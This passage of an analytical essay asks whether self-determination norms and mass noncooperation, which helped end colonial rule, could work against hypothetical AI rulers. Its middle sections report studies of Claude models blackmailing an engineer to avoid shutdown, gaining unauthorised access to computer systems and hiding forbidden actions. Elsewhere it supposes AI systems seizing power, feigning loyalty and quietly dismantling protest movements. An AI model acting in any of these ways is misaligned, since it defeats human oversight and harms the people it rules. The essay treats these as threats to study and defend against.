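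Countries that still governed themselves would be better allies, because they would have a direct interest in stopping AI rule from spreading. They could shelter resistance movements, as China sheltered the Viet Minh, and supply them with AI as well as weapons. Open-weight models would be particularly useful because an AI ruler could not recall copies already downloaded, though it could try to seize the chips needed to run them. But free countries could pressure an AI ruler only if it needed something from them. A ruler that imported its chips would be vulnerable, as Britain was in 1956, while one that made its own would be harder to pressure, more like the Soviet Union.

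AI systems that remained loyal to people would be the best patrons, because they would not seek territory or a better deal with the other side. But it would be hard to tell which systems were loyal before a conflict, when disloyal ones would have good reason to behave well. Loyal systems would also need their own computing power and electricity to match a hostile AI ruler, so people would have to give them these resources in advance. If people chose disloyal systems instead, they would be giving their next rulers the means to take power.

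## Did the idea of self-determination end colonial rule?

Self-determination is the principle that a people has the right to choose its own government. In 1900 hardly any European government thought it applied to Africans or Asians, but by the end of 1960 no member of the United Nations would vote against applying it to them. Most colonies became independent in the decades around this change. Scholars disagree about whether the idea helped free them or the colonial powers accepted it because they already had other reasons to leave.

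### From Europe to everyone

President Woodrow Wilson made self-determination famous in his speeches of 1918, although Lenin and other Russian revolutionaries were already using the phrase. Wilson was thinking mainly of Poles, Czechs and other Europeans. In his Fourteen Points, he promised only that the interests of a colony's population would have "equal weight" with the claims of the government ruling it.

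Erez Manela's *The Wilsonian Moment* (2007) follows people in Egypt, India, China and Korea who believed Wilson's call for self-determination applied to them. Egyptian nationalists wanted to send a delegation to the Paris peace conference. In March 1919 Britain arrested their leader, Saad Zaghlul, and the arrest set off a national uprising. That month crowds in Korea, which Japan had annexed in 1910, demanded independence, and Japanese forces killed between 550 and 7,500 people. Wilson helped neither country. Manela argues that the disappointment led many people who had hoped for reform within the empires to seek independence instead.

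The victors of the First World War shared out Germany's colonies and much of the Ottoman empire as "mandates" of the League of Nations. The League's Covenant described the inhabitants as "not yet able to stand by themselves" and made governing them a trust. The ruling powers had to report every year to a commission in Geneva, which could embarrass them but not overrule them. They had conceded that foreign rule needed justification, but they could still decide when to end it.

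In 1941 Roosevelt and Churchill promised to respect the right of all peoples to choose their form of government, but Churchill soon told Parliament that they had mainly meant countries under Nazi rule. The United Nations Charter of 1945 includes self-determination in its first article but gives no date for any colony's independence.

By 1960 the UN had grown from 51 members to 99, and many of the new members were former colonies. On 14 December the General Assembly adopted the *Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* (1960), or Resolution 1514. The declaration described foreign subjugation as a denial of fundamental human rights. It also rejected the League's reasoning about readiness by ruling out inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparation as a pretext for delaying independence.

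The General Assembly adopted the declaration by 89 votes to 0, with nine abstentions. According to *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 1514*, 43 African and Asian countries sponsored it after the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, first proposed the subject. Britain, France, Belgium, Portugal, Spain, South Africa, Australia, the United States and the Dominican Republic abstained. In 1963 the Assembly adopted *The situation with regard to the implementation of the Declaration* by 95 votes to 0, with six abstentions. Australia voted in favour this time, and Belgium abstained again.

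In *Worldmaking after Empire* (2019), the political theorist Adom Getachew argues that Wilson used self-determination to preserve racial hierarchy. In her account, anticolonial leaders such as Ghana's Kwame Nkrumah turned it into something new, a right that every people held, rather than spreading Wilson's principle. Manela and Getachew agree that the rulers did not offer this right to their colonies and that people under foreign rule had to claim it themselves.

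The right they won applied mainly to territories geographically separate from the country that ruled them, under guidelines the Assembly adopted the day after Resolution 1514. Belgium, partly to embarrass its critics, had argued that Indigenous peoples inside independent states should be included too, but few governments agreed. The right therefore did little for most of the peoples who had lost their land to settlers. It did not help Tibetans either, although the Assembly referred to their right to self-determination in 1961.

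### How could an idea end foreign rule?

The idea of self-determination could end colonial rule only by influencing people who could make that rule harder or end it. One way it did this was by making people in the home country ashamed of how their colonies were ruled. In March 1959, guards at the Hola camp in Kenya beat eleven detainees to death. In Parliament that July, Enoch Powell, a Conservative who had once been a passionate imperialist, told his own government that Britain could not have one standard for Africans and another at home. Iain Macleod became colonial secretary that October and sped up independence across East Africa. He later said Hola had convinced him that the old methods could not continue, though he also thought that delay would lead to more bloodshed.

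A norm can also deprive rulers of their best arguments for staying in power. In the 1930s a British official could say that a colony needed several more generations to prepare for self-government, and few influential people would object. If a norm rules out unreadiness as an excuse, officials have to justify every further year of rule.

Serving the rulers can become disreputable. In 1945 Britain tried three Indian officers in Delhi for fighting alongside the Japanese after being captured by them. Much of the Indian public treated the officers as heroes. The court sentenced them to transportation for life, but the British commander-in-chief cancelled that part of the sentence, largely because he feared how Indian soldiers would react. Soldiers who had stayed loyal to Britain had reason to wonder how their neighbours would see them after independence.

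Finally, a norm gives movements a forum to make their case. When the General Assembly agreed to discuss Algeria in 1955, the French delegation walked out. The FLN opened an office in New York and lobbied delegates throughout the war, even when it was losing on the battlefield. The historian Matthew Connelly argues in *A Diplomatic Revolution* (2002) that this campaign abroad was decisive. It made France's military success more damaging politically, because reports of torture reached an audience that France cared about.

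### Did the idea matter, or only power and cost?

The political scientist Neta Crawford makes the fullest case for the idea's influence in *Argument and Change in World Politics* (2002). She argues that critics of empire made slavery indefensible, then forced labour, and finally colonial rule itself, with each success weakening the assumptions behind the next practice they challenged.

Britain's campaign against the slave trade is the best evidence that moral argument can overcome self-interest, and it cost far more than any government paid to free a colony. Britain banned its own trade in 1807, when it was still profitable, and spent decades suppressing other countries' trade. In a 1999 article, Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that the campaign cost Britain about 1.8% of national income a year for sixty years.

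Robert Jackson's essay *The Weight of Ideas in Decolonization* (1993) relies more on how widely independence spread. Many colonies had no means of forcing their rulers out, and some had very few people trained to run a state. The Congo had fewer than thirty university graduates in 1960. If strength had decided which colonies became independent, these should have stayed under foreign rule longer than the rest. Jackson concludes that independence had become a right that did not depend on strength or readiness. This is a good argument against the view that every colony won its freedom by force. It is weaker against the view that rulers left because of the cost, since they may not have wanted to keep paying for a poor colony.

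Sceptics think governments changed their principles after their interests had changed. The timing of Resolution 1514 supports them. When it passed in 1960, India had been independent for thirteen years, and France had already released fourteen African colonies that year. In an introductory note to the declaration, Edward McWhinney points out that decolonisation was already well under way, and that the sponsors chose the General Assembly because no colonial power had a veto there. They could win the vote partly because so many colonies had already become states. The idea of self-determination was also available in 1919, but Koreans and Egyptians gained very little from it then.

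In 2011, Erik Gartzke and Dominic Rohner made an economic case for the sceptical view, arguing that rising wages and economic development had made colonies less profitable. MacDonald falls between the two views, attributing the end of colonial rule to both lost profit and lost legitimacy.

The two camps probably disagree less than they seem to. In the earlier comparison, a ruler stays while the benefit of control (*B*) plus the expected loss from freeing people (*rL*) exceeds the cost of control (*C*). Shame adds *N* to *C*, so the ruler leaves when *C* + *N* is greater than *B* + *rL*. Macmillan's officials had found the economic arguments evenly balanced, so even a small *N* could be decisive, whereas in 1919 the same amount of shame would have changed nothing. If this is right, the idea of self-determination helped to end empires in the 1950s and 1960s, but only because holding them was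 no longer clearly worthwhile.

### Portugal's refusal

Portugal is the best test case, because its government openly resisted the norm for more than thirteen years after the vote. It had renamed its colonies "overseas provinces" in 1951, and when it joined the UN in 1955 it claimed to have no colonies to report on. After revolt broke out in Angola in 1961, it gave Africans formal citizenship and soon abolished the labour laws that its critics attacked most. Foreign criticism therefore had some effect, but the government cited these reforms as a reason to stay.

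International pressure on Portugal kept growing. In 1970 Pope Paul VI received leaders of three African liberation movements, which seriously embarrassed the Catholic dictatorship. In July 1973 *The Times* reported that Portuguese troops had massacred villagers at Wiriyamu in Mozambique, days before Caetano visited London. That November the UN General Assembly welcomed the independence of Guinea-Bissau by 93 votes to 7, although Portuguese soldiers still held its capital. None of this persuaded Caetano to give up the colonies, and the officers who overthrew him in 1974 were reacting largely to the burden of the wars.

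Portugal's long refusal shows that the norm was not enough, but it may have affected what happened after the coup. General Spínola, who became president, wanted to keep Portugal and its colonies together in a federation. Twenty years earlier, other governments might have accepted that as a reasonable compromise, but in 1974 he found little support for it abroad, in Africa or among the younger officers. In July a new law recognised the colonies' right to independence. The federation might have failed even without the norm, because the liberation movements had armies in the field and many Portuguese soldiers refused to go on fighting.

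East Timor is some evidence that the norm of self-determination can preserve a people's claim to independence until their ruler weakens. The UN never recognised Indonesia's annexation of the former Portuguese colony. In 1999, after a financial crisis and the fall of Indonesia's long-serving dictator, a new president allowed a vote, and 78.5% of voters rejected remaining part of Indonesia. By then the occupation had lasted 24 years and killed at least 100,000 people.

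### Who was listening?

Moral appeals worked only where the rulers, or someone they depended on, already held values the ruled could appeal to. Britain and France claimed to govern by consent at home, so colonised people could ask why the same principle did not apply to them. Ho Chi Minh began Vietnam's 1945 declaration of independence by quoting the American Declaration of Independence and the French Declaration of the Rights of Man. France still went to war with him, which shows that a government can long deny its colonies the rights it claims to uphold at home.

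Which values the rulers held also mattered. In the sixteenth century the friar Bartolomé de las Casas appealed to the Spanish crown's duty as a Christian ruler, and in 1542 Charles V banned the enslavement of Indigenous people. But Christian duty, as Charles understood it, required him to govern them better, not to leave. Many later reformers likewise cared sincerely about colonised people's health and schooling but never thought of letting them decide such things for themselves.

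Rulers can also hold the right value but make an exception to it. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, who worked for the East India Company for 35 years, wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that despotism was "a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians" if it improved them. Mill's successors already valued liberty, so anticolonial leaders had to show them that denying it to colonized people was indefensible.

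### Would AI rulers listen?

AI rulers might seem more open to arguments for self-determination than conquerors like Cortés were. Today's AI systems learn from vast amounts of human writing, including the arguments that discredited empire, and their developers then train them towards stated values. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models on a document describing the character it wants them to have. That document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), gives high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight and forbids Claude to help disempower humanity.

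But AI systems can know the arguments for self-determination without being moved by them, and they have also read Mill's exception and the League's Covenant. An AI ruler that cared about human welfare might decide that people were not yet able to stand by themselves. If it really did run hospitals and courts better than they could, it would have stronger evidence for this than any colonial official had. Under Resolution 1514, self-rule is a right that does not depend on competence, but an AI ruler would find that convincing only if it valued people's right to decide as well as their welfare.

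The evidence on how deeply training changes an AI is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked with older Claude models that sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. They first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in very similar situations, which cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%.

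The more encouraging result came from training that looked nothing like the test. The researchers wrote conversations in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. A small set of these conversations worked as well as a set of near-copies of the test that was 28 times larger, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. If training on reasons carries over to unfamiliar situations, it might also carry over to holding power, which would be very unfamiliar to an AI.

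In the same work, however, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the values belonged to a part it was playing. Even after the constitutional training, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not test, and that the methods may not scale to more capable models.

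By December the evidence was less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey adds that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes it harder to tell what they value. The two accounts, both from Anthropic, are compatible, since values can carry over under good conditions and still often fail to. The later account deserves more weight here because it draws on more capable models and on incidents outside fictional tests.

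A deeper problem with relying on an AI ruler's conscience is that the AI systems that took power against people's will are the ones whose training is most likely to have failed. Suppose training works on 95% of the AI systems that could take over, and a system has a 0.1% chance of seizing power if its training worked and a 10% chance if it failed. Only about 16% of the systems that seized power would then hold the intended values. These numbers are invented, but whenever good values make a seizure less likely, systems with good values will be a smaller share of those that seize power than of those that could. So it would be a mistake to judge how an AI ruler would respond to a moral appeal by how politely today's models discuss human rights. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) considers most current models fairly well aligned but is still very worried about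 future ones.

Mill's example makes this a little less bleak, because people who valued liberty did help to run an empire. An AI system might similarly respect self-rule in general but take power anyway, perhaps because it thought that only it could prevent a war. There is already some sign of this kind of reasoning. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed several incidents of unauthorised access to computer systems partly to "motivated reasoning" by its models. People could argue that the emergency was over, but a ruler that is good at finding exceptions can always find another, and the British kept finding them for almost two centuries after Plassey.

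Britain also left India generations after conquering it. Conquerors such as Clive and Pizarro were never persuaded to give back what they had taken. Moral appeals succeeded with later generations, who had grown up with different ideas and had not taken part in the conquest. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that AI rulers could preserve their original goals, and rulers that did so would be like a conquering generation that was never replaced.

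An appeal would have a better chance if people had voluntarily handed over power, a little at a time, to systems they trusted, since that wouldn't imply that the training had failed. Even then, the rulers might fear what people would do with their freedom. In the earlier example, an AI ruler spent 5 units a year on control to avoid an expected loss of 20, so it would free people only if it valued their right to govern themselves at more than 15 units a year.

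The other ways the norm worked would depend on who else had power. Human officials could make serving AI rulers disreputable only if the rulers needed human officials. Movements would have a forum only if some governments remained outside AI control. An AI ruler whose training had failed might still rely on other AI systems to run its police and courts, and if their training had worked, people could appeal to them instead. A cautious ruler would probably try to replace those systems with copies of itself before people could appeal to them.

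## Does mass noncooperation still work against modern repression?

Moral appeals depend on what the rulers value, but noncooperation could work even on rulers who feel no shame, because it withdraws the work, taxes, obedience and trade that keep them in power. It has brought down many governments, but it has failed more often since about 2010. Governments now also have digital tools for finding participants.

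### How refusal becomes a loss of power

The standard theory comes from the American political scientist Gene Sharp. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, Sharp argues that rulers get all their power from the cooperation of the people and institutions they govern. Brian Martin's 1989 review, *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, lists the theory's sources of power as authority, human resources, skills and knowledge, intangible factors such as habits of obedience, material resources, and sanctions, meaning the ability to punish. Even punishment depends on police officers, judges and jailers who follow orders.

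Suppose railway workers strike against a dictator. Coal stops reaching the power stations, factories close and tax revenue falls. If the police can arrest 1,000 people a day, each striker's daily risk of arrest is 10% when 10,000 people are on strike but only 0.1% when a million are, so the strike becomes safer to join as it grows. The dictator may then order troops to shoot. Brutal attacks on peaceful people can cause outrage, which brings in more protesters and drives away some of the ruler's supporters. Sharp called this effect "political jiu-jitsu", according to *Power in Nonviolence Theory* in The Oxford International Encyclopedia of Peace. Soldiers and officials start to ignore orders, and business owners look for a deal. Eventually the dictator has to give in or has nobody left who will carry out orders.

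Refusal hurts a ruler only if it comes from people whom the ruler needs and can't easily replace, though the theory can make it sound as if everyone's consent counts equally. A government that lives on oil revenue can survive a teachers' strike much more easily than an oil workers' strike. The settlers who wanted Cherokee land in Georgia would have lost almost nothing if the Cherokee had refused to work for them.

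### India, 1920 to 1947

Britain depended on Indians, who made up most of its Indian army and police, collected its taxes and bought its cloth. In 1920 the Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, adopted Mohandas Gandhi's plan to withdraw this cooperation, and Gandhi promised self-rule within a year. Supporters gave up British titles, left government schools, avoided the courts and burned foreign cloth. The value of cloth imports fell by more than 40% in a year, though trade was also in a slump. In February 1922 a crowd at Chauri Chaura burned a police station and killed 22 policemen. Gandhi called off the campaign, and Britain jailed him the next month.

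The second campaign began in 1930 with a protest against the salt laws, which taxed salt and barred Indians from making their own. Gandhi told the viceroy his plan in advance, walked about 240 miles to the coast and picked up a lump of salt. Millions of people then broke the salt laws or boycotted British goods. In Gujarat, village headmen who helped collect the land tax resigned. In Peshawar, two platoons of Indian soldiers refused to act against unarmed crowds. Sharp's theory predicts this kind of disobedience, but it did not spread through the army.

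Britain jailed about 60,000 people in 1930 during Gandhi's civil disobedience campaign. The next March the viceroy released most of them and let people on the coast make salt for their own use, but he kept the salt tax and did not promise independence. When Gandhi resumed the campaign in 1932, Britain banned Congress organisations, seized their property and arrested their leaders within days. The movement had faded by 1934.

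A new constitution in 1935 gave elected Indian ministers control of most provincial affairs, and Congress soon governed eight of the eleven provinces. In August 1942 Congress demanded that Britain leave at once. Britain arrested the Congress leaders before they could organise anything, and crowds attacked railways, telegraph lines and police stations. The government used more than fifty battalions to put down the revolt, killed at least 1,000 people and regained control of most areas within about two months.

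None of the three campaigns forced Britain out, so historians disagree about how much credit they deserve. Judith Brown, a biographer of Gandhi, argues that civil resistance never made British rule impossible, and gives more weight to the Second World War and Britain's changing interests. Bipan Chandra and colleagues argue in *India's Struggle for Independence* (1988) that each campaign weakened the belief that British rule was benevolent and unbeatable, until even loyal officials doubted it.

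The last two years of British rule give Chandra's side some support. About 20,000 sailors of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied in February 1946, and that September the viceroy, Lord Wavell, advised London that Britain could not govern the whole of India for more than another year and a half. By then Britain was short of money and had other growing reasons to leave. The campaigns probably did less to decide when Britain left than to keep it from rebuilding its authority after the war and to ensure that a national party was ready to take over. Even on this generous reading, noncooperation took 27 years to work against a ruler that depended heavily on Indian cooperation.

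### The record of 323 campaigns

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) is the best-known attempt to measure how often such campaigns succeed. It compares 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which aimed to replace a government, end a foreign occupation or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%.

The study counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. It counted major concessions short of the goal as limited success. Under the two-year limit, the Indian revolt of 1942 was not a success on its own, since independence came five years later. Many movements used both violent and nonviolent methods, and the study classed each by its main one.

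Stephan and Chenoweth think peaceful campaigns attract more people, and that members of a government will more readily bargain with, or defect to, opponents who aren't trying to kill them. In their model of campaigns that faced violent repression, large-scale disobedience in the security forces more than quadrupled the chances of success. It occurred in 52% of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of successful violent ones. But they found that nonviolent methods had no significant effect on whether this disobedience happened, although their theory predicts one. Their measure did leave out civil servants and business owners, whose defection can also bring down a government.

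Nonviolent methods helped much more against governments than against foreign rulers. Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) report only a slight advantage for nonviolent campaigns against occupation. No nonviolent campaign for secession succeeded, and only four of 41 violent ones did. According to Dollbaum and Borbáth, Manekin and Mitts (2022) found that nonviolent campaigns by excluded or minority ethnic groups succeeded less often than those by other groups.

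One possible reason is what the peace researcher Johan Galtung called social distance. A soldier may refuse to shoot people who speak his language and might include his cousin, but obey an order to shoot people who seem foreign to him. AI rulers would be more socially distant from people than any human rulers have been from their subjects, so the 53% figure is probably too high a starting estimate of noncooperation's chances under AI rule.

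### How much of the advantage is real?

The most serious criticism is that the data probably leave out nonviolent campaigns that failed. A peaceful movement that the police break up in its first week rarely gets into the history books, whereas a failed armed revolt kills people and gets a name. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledged this problem and asked experts to suggest missing cases. According to *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak 2023), the political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq later identified 13 missing campaigns in South America. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those succeeded.

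Dworschak re-ran the eight main statistical models in the 2011 book, which are meant to isolate the effect of nonviolence by controlling for factors such as the type of government and the number of participants. In three of the eight, that effect was not statistically significant on its own. The book's table had marked it as significant because it was jointly significant with the number of participants. On average, adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was enough to overturn the main finding.

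That applies only to the adjusted comparison, not the raw one. In the data, 53% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, so about 104 failures would have to be missing for every 100 campaigns recorded for the true rate to be as low as 26%. The adjusted models are more fragile partly because some use only 134 of the 323 campaigns. Controlling for the number of participants may also hide part of the effect, if peaceful methods work by attracting more people. But the raw comparison can't establish that peaceful methods caused the successes, since people may take up arms mainly where peaceful protest is hopeless.

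The dispute continues. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, conclude that the book misreported some results and that the data give no clear basis for a large nonviolent advantage, but that this is not evidence that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan issued corrected tables in April 2026, and Chenoweth's *Data Projects* lists a working paper by the two from that August, "Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong". For people under AI rule, the comparison with violence matters less than whether unarmed campaigns can win at all against rulers willing to shoot, and the cases show that they sometimes can.

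### The 3.5% figure

Chenoweth also originated the claim that no government can withstand active opposition by 3.5% of its population. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) notes that the figure refers to participation at a campaign's peak. In the United States, that would mean about 12 million people taking part at once.

The 3.5% rule describes past campaigns and is not a law. Few campaigns have been that large, and many succeeded with fewer people. People also join a movement when it already seems to be winning, so a huge crowd may be a sign of success more than its cause. Chenoweth has since identified two exceptions, a revolt in Brunei in 1962 and the uprising in Bahrain that began in 2011. Serbia may be another. About 300,000 people, more than 4% of the population, demonstrated in Belgrade in March 2025, but President Aleksandar Vučić was still in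 office at the end of that year. But the protesters had begun by demanding accountability for a deadly collapse at a railway station, not the president's removal.

Bahrain is the most worrying exception. Most of its citizens are Shia Muslims, but the royal family is Sunni and had filled its security forces with Sunnis, many of them recruited abroad. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent reinforcements in March 2011. There were many protesters, but they had few relatives or neighbours among the soldiers and police they faced.

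### Why have campaigns become less successful?

*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) reports that 65% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34% since 2010. In the later period, 8% of armed campaigns succeeded. *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (Chenoweth and Cebul 2026) reports that 91 of 199 nonviolent campaigns (46%) succeeded from 1990 to 2020. The Nonviolent Action Lab at Harvard's Ash Center reports that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures unless the lab uses a much stricter test of success.

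Chenoweth mostly blames changes in the movements.

- **Size.** The average campaign involved 2.7% of the population at its peak in the 1990s, but only 1.3% since 2010.
- **Methods.** Organisers now rely too much on demonstrations, which are easier to arrange than a general strike but do less economic damage.
- **Organisation.** Social media can fill a square overnight, but the crowd may have nobody who can plan the next step or negotiate for it.
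- **Violence at the edges.** The share of nonviolent movements with a violent fringe rose from about a third to more than half. This gives governments an excuse for repression and puts off potential supporters.

The other explanation is that governments have learned to counter these campaigns. According to Waging Nonviolence (2017), Chenoweth groups their methods into keeping elites loyal, infiltrating and dividing the opposition, and strengthening their own claims to legitimacy. Greater brutality seems to explain less. Peace Science Digest reports that 92% of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 faced some lethal violence, but 80% of campaigns between 1900 and 2006 did too.

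Chenoweth finds little historical support for the view that governments have become harder to overthrow. But armed campaigns have become less successful as well as peaceful ones, and poor organising by peaceful protesters can't explain the armed campaigns' decline. The loss of Cold War patrons might, though stronger governments would explain both declines. Stronger governments and poor organising also overlap as explanations. Police agents sometimes provoke the violence at the edges of a movement, and organisers who expect the police to read their messages may avoid building an organisation at all.

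Part of the fall in the success rate may not be real. People started at least 96 nonviolent campaigns in the 2010s, compared with 60 in the decade before, and a method that becomes popular will attract movements with little chance of winning. Phones and social media also make failed protests much more likely to be recorded. If earlier failures are missing from the data, the true success rate in the 1990s was lower than 65%, and the decline since then has been smaller than it looks.

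### Facial recognition in China

Governments usually buy surveillance equipment where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might make it look as if cameras cause protests. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem in its study of China. Its data cover 9,267 episodes of unrest and nearly three million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

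They first confirmed that local police bought more facial recognition after unrest. They then used the weather to predict when unrest was likely in each prefecture, a unit of local government. Protests elsewhere in China can prompt people with a grievance to protest too, but bad weather can keep them at home. This let them check whether the same conditions led to less unrest where the police had already bought more of the technology.

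An increase of one standard deviation in a prefecture's past police purchases of AI reduced the effect of weather that favored protest by about a quarter. Where the police had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, a similar increase halved the effect. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by other government departments, which suggests that the reduction came from the police's ability to identify people.

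The design is good, but prefectures did not buy the technology at random, the estimates are imprecise, and the data on unrest depend on what the news media reported. Beraja and colleagues also warn against concluding that China's stability rests mainly on AI. They measured local protests, most of which were far smaller than a campaign to change a government.

Another of their results bears directly on Sharp's theory. Police departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers the following year, and hired a larger share of them for desk jobs. The technology therefore helped the police find protesters and also reduced the number of officers whose refusal to obey could hurt the government.

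China's surveillance system seems to have been better at stopping protests from becoming a movement than at preventing them. In November 2022, after a fire killed ten people in Ürümqi, the country had its largest protests in decades. Crowds in many cities demanded an end to strict COVID controls, and some called for Xi Jinping to resign. Police used phone data and cameras to trace people who had attended, and the protests stopped within days. But the government dropped most of the controls in early December. They were already expensive and failing, so the protests may only have hastened their end.

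### Protests from 2024 to 2026

Recent uprisings elsewhere show how much still depends on the people who enforce a government's orders.

| Protests | Digital measures | Security forces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, 2024 | Internet shutdown | Killed hundreds, but the army then refused to fire on crowds | Prime minister fled |
| Kenya, 2024 | Alleged phone tracking | Killed dozens and stayed loyal | President withdrew a tax bill but kept power |
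| Nepal, 2025 | Ban on 26 social media platforms | Police killed 19 people in a day, but the army did not save the government | Prime minister resigned |
| Madagascar, 2025 | No general shutdown | An elite army unit joined the protesters | The army took power |
| Tanzania, 2025 | Internet shutdown | Killed more than 1,000 and stayed loyal | Government kept power |
| Iran, 2026 | Near-total internet blackout | Killed thousands and stayed loyal | Government survived the protests |

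In these six cases, the government fell when a decisive part of the security forces stopped defending it, whether or not it had restricted the internet. The pattern is only suggestive, since these are well-known cases and soldiers may desert a government because they see it is about to fall. But it fits what Stephan and Chenoweth found about disobedience in the security forces.

Some digital measures made matters worse for the government. Nepal's ban on social media brought young people onto the streets, and they kept protesting after it was lifted. In Serbia, Amnesty International reported in December 2024 that the authorities had put spyware on activists' phones, yet the protests grew for months afterwards. Internet shutdowns are also crude, because they cut the government off from much of what people are saying and stop businesses from working. In Tanzania and Iran, shutdowns made it harder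 for protesters to coordinate and for the outside world to see the killings, but the governments still relied on men willing to shoot.

Successful protests did not always give protesters power. Soldiers now rule Madagascar, and in Nepal the interim prime minister shut out the young people who had led the protests, according to a New York Times journalist quoted by Goat in *Can Gen Z uprisings succeed where other protest movements failed?* Chenoweth and Cebul think that movements without leaders have trouble controlling violence and making credible promises in negotiations. The same weakness would matter if people had to bargain with an AI ruler, because they would need someone who could credibly promise to call off a strike.

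### What would AI change?

An AI ruler could take away the safety in numbers. In the earlier example, a striker's daily risk fell to 0.1% because the police could arrest only 1,000 of the million strikers a day. A ruler that could identify all million from their phones and faces could freeze their bank accounts the same afternoon, without arresting anyone. Governments could already do some of this, but they need human staff to handle mistakes and appeals, and an AI ruler might not.

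AI systems could also act before a movement grew. Political jiu-jitsu requires an event that outrages people, such as soldiers shooting a crowd. If AI systems read most messages and identified the first few hundred organisers, they could move one to another city, offer another a good job and quietly turn the rest against each other. Nobody would die, and most people might never learn that a movement had begun.

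Noncooperation nevertheless has an advantage over armed revolt under heavy surveillance, because it doesn't depend on secrecy. An army can capture or kill a guerrilla it has identified, whereas Gandhi told the viceroy his plans and his followers went to jail openly. A government that identifies every striker still has to get their work done. Freezing a million bank accounts would punish the strikers, but it would also remove a million customers and taxpayers, and it might leave power stations without engineers. Losing the engineers would restrain an AI ruler only if it needed them.

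## Would AI rulers depend on people, as past rulers did?

Britain needed Indians' help to rule India because it never had nearly enough of its own people there. According to Open's *The Un-Indian Civil Service*, about 31,000 Britons lived in India in 1805, of whom 22,000 worked for the army and 2,000 for the civil administration. By 1931 there were 168,000 Britons in a country of about 300 million people, but only 4,000 worked in civil government, or one for every 75,000 people.

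The Indian Civil Service, which held the key posts, was smaller still. Ewing writes in *Administering India* that it never had more than 1,200 members, who oversaw about 250 districts. An average district had more than a million people, so the officer in charge relied on Indian clerks, tax collectors and police.

The East India Company, which governed until 1858, also relied on Indian soldiers, known as sepoys, for 80 to 90% of its army. In 1857 there were more than 230,000 of them, while the National Army Museum counts 35,000 British soldiers on the subcontinent.

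### Robinson's theory of empire

In the 1970s the British historian Ronald Robinson built a theory of empire on this dependence. Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues explain in *Cooperation and Empire* that Robinson argued that local people who worked with the colonial state helped to create empires, then to preserve them and finally to dissolve them.

These local intermediaries had to satisfy two sides. A chief who collected taxes for the British kept his position and gained protection from his rivals. But he could collect the taxes only while his people accepted him, so he had to shield them from the worst demands. If the British asked for too much, he had to refuse them or lose his followers, and either way the British lost the taxes. They could appoint someone else, but a replacement often had less standing. Robinson thought colonial rulers left when they ran out of people willing and able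 to do this work. On this view, a nationalist movement could end colonial rule by winning over the intermediaries, without defeating the army.

Bührer and colleagues think the theory is partly a truism, and that it divides people too neatly into colonisers and colonised. They also stress that colonial states usually turned to violence when cooperation failed. Some intermediaries served rulers they knew to be harmful. Ghulam Husain Khan, an official from a family that had long served Indian rulers, offered his services to the British in the 1770s, although he described how the Company's corruption was draining Bengal's wealth. Many people would probably also work for AI rulers they knew to be harmful.

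### The mutinies of 1857 and 1946

In May 1857 sepoys at Meerut mutinied after the army jailed men for refusing cartridges they believed were greased with cow and pig fat. They marched to Delhi and proclaimed the Mughal emperor their leader. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Sepoy Mutiny*, 45 of the Bengal Army's 74 sepoy regiments rebelled. David (2001), in *The Bengal Army and the outbreak of the Indian Mutiny*, gives more weight to professional grievances, poor relations with officers and lax discipline, and argues that the sepoys used caste to hide other complaints.

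The British lost much of their largest army to the mutiny, but they still won. According to the National Army Museum, the Company's other two armies, in Madras and Bombay, were relatively unaffected. Sikhs, Punjabi Muslims and Gurkhas fought for the British, partly because they feared a return to Mughal rule. The British retook Delhi in September and had largely crushed the revolt by the end of 1858. They then made another mutiny harder by raising the British share of the army to about a third, keeping most of the artillery in British hands and recruiting more men from Punjab and Nepal.

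The naval mutiny of 1946 was much smaller. Meyer's *The Royal Indian Navy Mutiny of 1946* says it began on 18 February at a signals base in Bombay, where sailors refused food after their commander insulted them. They also wanted better meals, the same pay as British sailors and the release of political prisoners. Up to 20,000 sailors joined, though some estimates are below 15,000. The army sent Indian troops against them, and the leaders of Congress and of the Muslim League, the main Muslim party, urged them to surrender. The sailors gave up within a week.

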